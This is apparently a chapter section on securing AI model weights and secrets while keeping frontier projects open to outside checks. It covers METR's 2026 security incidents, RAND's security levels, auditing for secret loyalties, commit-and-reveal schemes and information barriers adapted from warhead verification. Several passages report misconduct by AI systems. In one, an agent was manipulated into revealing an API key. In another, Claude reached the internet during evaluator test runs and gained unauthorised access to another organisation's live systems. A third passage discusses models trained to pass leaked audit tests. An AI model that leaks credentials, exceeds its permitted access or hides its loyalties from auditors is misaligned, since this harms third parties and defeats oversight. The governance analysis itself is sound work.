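Each outside evaluator is another organisation an intruder can attack, though evaluators do not usually make a model public. METR (2026) disclosed two such attacks on its own systems.

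In March 2026 one of METR's researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the AI-written software silently disabled the login. An intruder got one of the agents to reveal the key that METR used for a developer's public models, and over three weeks used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use a lot of computing, and because the developer had donated the credits, so METR had no bill to pay.

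In May, after a tip-off, METR discovered that attackers were using AI agents to probe its public systems and were trying to trick its staff. They seemed to want money and perhaps access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results. The database should not have contained output from sensitive models, but some was there. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same web address in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen private data.

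METR considers both incidents near-misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. It showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording.

The losses could have been worse, because METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards. A thief with such a key can query the model until somebody notices and cancels the key, but does not get the weights. Evaluators should therefore use a key whenever that is enough to answer their question. If they need the weights, they should work on the company's own machines, so that no copy leaves the company.

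A model can also reach the internet through an evaluator's test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude reached the internet from, or while interacting with, the environment of Irregular, an outside evaluator. In each incident, Claude then gained unauthorised access to another organisation's live systems.

### Key holders and custodians

An approver who signs the hash of a finished model does not need to see the weights, and a thief who steals that approver's key cannot approve a change with it alone. Approvers who review training code or data learn much more, so they are useful targets even for a spy who does not want their keys.

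A custodian with a complete copy of the weights is an even more attractive target. Suppose five custodians each have a 2% chance of a successful break-in over a year. If all five hold complete copies, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6%. If they instead hold shares of a key to one encrypted copy, and any three shares open it, the chance that thieves get enough shares is about 0.008%, and the thieves still need the encrypted file. Both figures depend on the break-ins being independent, so the custodians should not all use the same cloud company or security software.

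### RAND's security levels

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation, whose *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 experts. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a system should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
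| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. An undated talk, *Security*, gives a lower estimate, with most companies just finishing SL2, and the speaker says that none of this is public. Outsiders therefore can't be sure how well a company protects its weights, let alone how much an evaluator's visit would weaken that protection.

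Some of RAND's recommendations have moved closer to ordinary practice. In 2024, RAND called confidential computing a major improvement that was not yet ready for production use, and Apple now uses it to serve customers. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the highest security level.

RAND's security levels address theft, but several of the measures would also hinder a faction. SL3 includes having several people approve sensitive access and frequently checking systems for unauthorised changes. SL5 requires supervised access for everyone, which should include the chief executive.

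Other security measures conflict with outside checks. SL4 lists "preventing third-party access" among its personnel measures, and a company could cite that to turn evaluators away. SL5 rules out backup ways of retrieving keys, which makes it hard to let outside custodians open a deposited model. A project that wants both security and outside checks would need to write exceptions for named outsiders and protect those exceptions as carefully as the weights.

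### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Stealing weights means copying large files, but a person can reveal a training method in conversation. RAND extended its security levels to such secrets in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identified 44 ways these secrets could leak. The experts consulted for the paper thought leaks through people were highly feasible for attackers of every level, including amateurs.

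These secrets are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival that learns a year's worth of improvements could therefore get roughly three times as much effective computing power from the same chips.

Evaluators looking for capture can often avoid learning such secrets. To find out who used a model without safeguards, they need names, times and conversations, but not details of how the company trained the model. Replay checks are harder to do without revealing secrets, because the verifier needs the code and data and will remember some of what they contain.

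### What a faction learns from the checks

Publishing an audit's tests lets other experts judge them, but it also lets a faction train its model to pass. Suppose an audit catches 90% of secret loyalties if the faction hasn't seen the tests, but only 20% if it has. If the probability of a secret loyalty was 5% before the audit, a clean result lowers it to about 0.5% if the tests stayed secret, but only to about 4% if they leaked. For readers who think there is a 30% chance of a leak, the probability falls to about 1.6%.

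Some checks remain just as secure when everyone knows how they work. A verifier can publish the rule for replaying training steps, because the faction still cannot predict which steps a fair random draw will pick. Cryptographers have long preferred methods that stay secure when an opponent knows everything except the key.

Auditors searching for a hidden loyalty cannot rely on this so easily, because they do not have a complete list of situations to draw from. They can publish their general method and its error rates, keep the test conversations secret, and write new ones for each audit. Inspectors can likewise announce that they will visit about four times a year but keep the dates secret.

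### Secrecy as cover for a faction

Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a faction that wants to avoid inspection can cite theft, foreign spies or national security, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether that is its real reason.

Governments have used secrecy to hide ordinary failures. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The government refused to release the accident report, citing the secret equipment, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and gave no technical details of the equipment.

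Security measures inside a project can also reduce the number of potential witnesses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting methods is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need for their work. This is partly meant to limit how many people have complete knowledge. At the highest security levels, a company may also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would hinder spies but also any engineer who wanted to talk to a regulator.

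RAND's experts disagreed about how far to restrict access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to roughly the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. To illustrate the stakes, suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance of stealing the weights in a year and a 10% chance of reporting a capture they could see.

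| People with access | A theft within a year | Somebody reports a capture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 14% | 96% |
| 10 | 5% | 65% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 27% |

On these numbers, cutting access from 100 people to 30 is clearly worthwhile, because it makes theft much less likely and a report of a capture only a little less likely. Cutting access from ten people to three makes theft only slightly less likely but more than halves the chance that somebody reports a capture.

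A project can often avoid this choice by letting people see what happens to the weights without letting them copy the weights. RAND recommends software that lets people use the weights without being able to copy them. A company could give ten people direct access and let several hundred read a record of each change's author, reason and hash. A spy who stole that record would learn much less than one who stole the weights.

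Evaluators face the same problem. METR gives each unreleased model a codename and shows the model's answers only to the researchers testing it (METR, 2026). This limits leaks, but it leaves fewer colleagues who could notice if a company had pressed those researchers to soften their findings. To guard against that, an evaluator could give one senior colleague outside the team access to everything.

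### How to reveal less

**Committing now and revealing later.** Auditors can publish a hash of their secret tests before an audit and release the tests a year later, once they have replaced them. Other experts can then judge whether the tests were any good and confirm that the auditors did not change them after publishing the hash. The same method works for censored reports. METR could combine each passage a company removed with a secret random string and publish a hash of the result. A parliamentary committee that later received both could check that nobody had edited the passage. Because of the delay, the public may learn about a bad audit too late.

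**Auditors can send their tests to the weights.** Their program can run on a sealed machine and send out only its results, as in *Attestable Audits*. The company can also limit how much data leaves the audit room. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the room's only connection lets out 100 megabytes a day, which is ample for written reports, copying the weights through it would take about 22 years. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work. An audit room should be easier to restrict than a service with millions of customers, though a data limit will not stop someone from describing a trade secret in two sentences.

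**Cleared inspectors** can read what the public cannot, because a government can vet them and make them legally liable for leaks. In a government project, however, a faction among the officials who grant clearances could revoke an inspector's clearance when it suited them, so a court or legislature should control the inspectors' access.

A company can give a reason for each redaction, and evaluators who have read the redacted passage can judge that reason, as METR did for Anthropic. "Trade secret" is a plausible reason to remove a description of a training method, but not the number of executives who use a model without safeguards.

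A zero-knowledge proof of training would reveal less than any of these, but nobody can yet produce one for a frontier model.

### How to inspect a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem for decades. To confirm that a country is dismantling its warheads, inspectors have to know that a sealed container holds a real one. A detailed scan could confirm this, but it would also reveal the warhead's design, which the host country wants to keep secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers from helping other states build such weapons.

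The standard solution is an information barrier, a device that measures an object in detail but shows the inspectors only a yes or a no. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. A typical inspection for plutonium would go like this:

1. Both sides agree on what the device will test, for example that the container holds plutonium, that the plutonium is weapons-grade and that there is more than a certain amount. They choose thresholds loose enough not to give away the exact design.
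2. The host puts the container into the device. One detector measures gamma rays, whose energies show which types of plutonium are present. Another counts neutrons, which helps to show how much there is.
3. A computer inside the device compares the measurements with the thresholds and turns on a green or red light for each test.
4. The device erases the measurements.

Neither side can trust a device that the other has built. The host worries that the inspectors' device will secretly store the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the host's device will always show green. One solution is for the two sides to design the device together and for the host to build ten copies. The inspectors pick one at random for the inspection and take the other nine home to dismantle. The host keeps the used one, in case it still contains secrets. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a 90% chance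 that the inspectors will take it apart. If it has rigged more than one, they are certain to take at least one apart. The United Kingdom and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, have built and tested an information barrier together.

A lump of the right plutonium could pass these tests without being a warhead. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing the suspect object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, without measuring the design of either. If neutrons sent through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to a detector, the host secretly loads that detector with 700 beforehand, so that it finishes at 1,000. The host prepares hundreds of detectors, each with the starting count that should bring it to 1,000. If the object is genuine, the inspectors see about 1,000 on every detector and learn nothing about the object's shape. If a dummy lets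 through enough neutrons to add 450 counts instead of 300, the first detector finishes at 1,150.

The host could try to cheat by loading the detector with 550 counts to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors toss a coin to decide which set is used on the suspect object and which on the genuine warhead. A set prepared for the dummy has a 50% chance of being used on the genuine warhead, where the counts will be wrong. After ten rounds with new detectors, the host's chance of not being caught is less than one in a thousand. Researchers demonstrated the idea in 2016 with patterns of steel and aluminium cubes, but no treaty has yet relied on it to verify warheads.

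An AI project could use an information barrier to answer exact questions, such as whether the hash of the model in use matches the hash in the audit report, whether three approvers signed every change since June, or whether every listed chip has reported in. A sealed computer could read the private records and show green for yes or red for no. Outsiders could choose that computer at random from several and take the others apart to inspect them.

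Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspectors can choose each question after seeing the previous answer. Ten questions of the form "Does the model have more than this many parameters?" can narrow the range of possible sizes to about a thousandth of its original width. The two sides should therefore agree on the full list of questions beforehand, as warhead inspectors do.

Warhead inspectors also know what signal plutonium produces in a detector, but no known measurement reliably distinguishes a model with a secret loyalty from one without. An information barrier's green light for "no secret loyalty" would therefore be only as reliable as the audit program behind it. Information barriers are best for checking hashes, signatures and chip counts.

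### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Claim it supports | Whom outsiders have to trust | What the project gives up, and to whom | Can the project take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | Content, in small part | The company, to use the prompts it publishes | Its instructions to the model, to everyone | No, though it can write new ones |
| Open weights | Serving, for downloaded copies; content, in part | Nobody, for the file itself | The model's full capability, to everyone | No |
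| Open weights, data and code | Training, exactly if outsiders can replay the run; content, in part | The people who replay the steps | The capability and the training method, to everyone | No |
| Private replay checks | Training | The verifier | Data, code and checkpoints, to the verifier | Access yes, knowledge no |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Training | The mathematics and the people who check the software | Hashes and proofs, to everyone | No, but they reveal very little |
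| Model audits | Content, in part | The auditors and their tools | Use of the model, and perhaps its weights and data, to the auditors | Access yes, knowledge no |
| Hardware attestation | Serving | The chip maker, the program's reviewers and whoever guards the building | Hashes and the serving program, to everyone or to reviewers | No, but they reveal little about the model |
| Compute accounting | Use, in part | The inspectors | Chip lists, power records and job records, to the inspectors | Access yes, knowledge no |
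| Embedded evaluators | Use, and parts of the other claims | The evaluators, and the company not to remove vital evidence | Internal logs, interviews and unreleased models, to the evaluators | Access yes, knowledge no |
| Multi-party approval | Control | Enough of the approvers, and the software that enforces the rule | Details of each change, to the approvers; hashes and signatures, to everyone | Keys yes, knowledge and published entries no |
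| Whistleblower channels | Any claim, if a witness speaks | The recipient of the reports | Whatever the witness reports, to the recipient | No |
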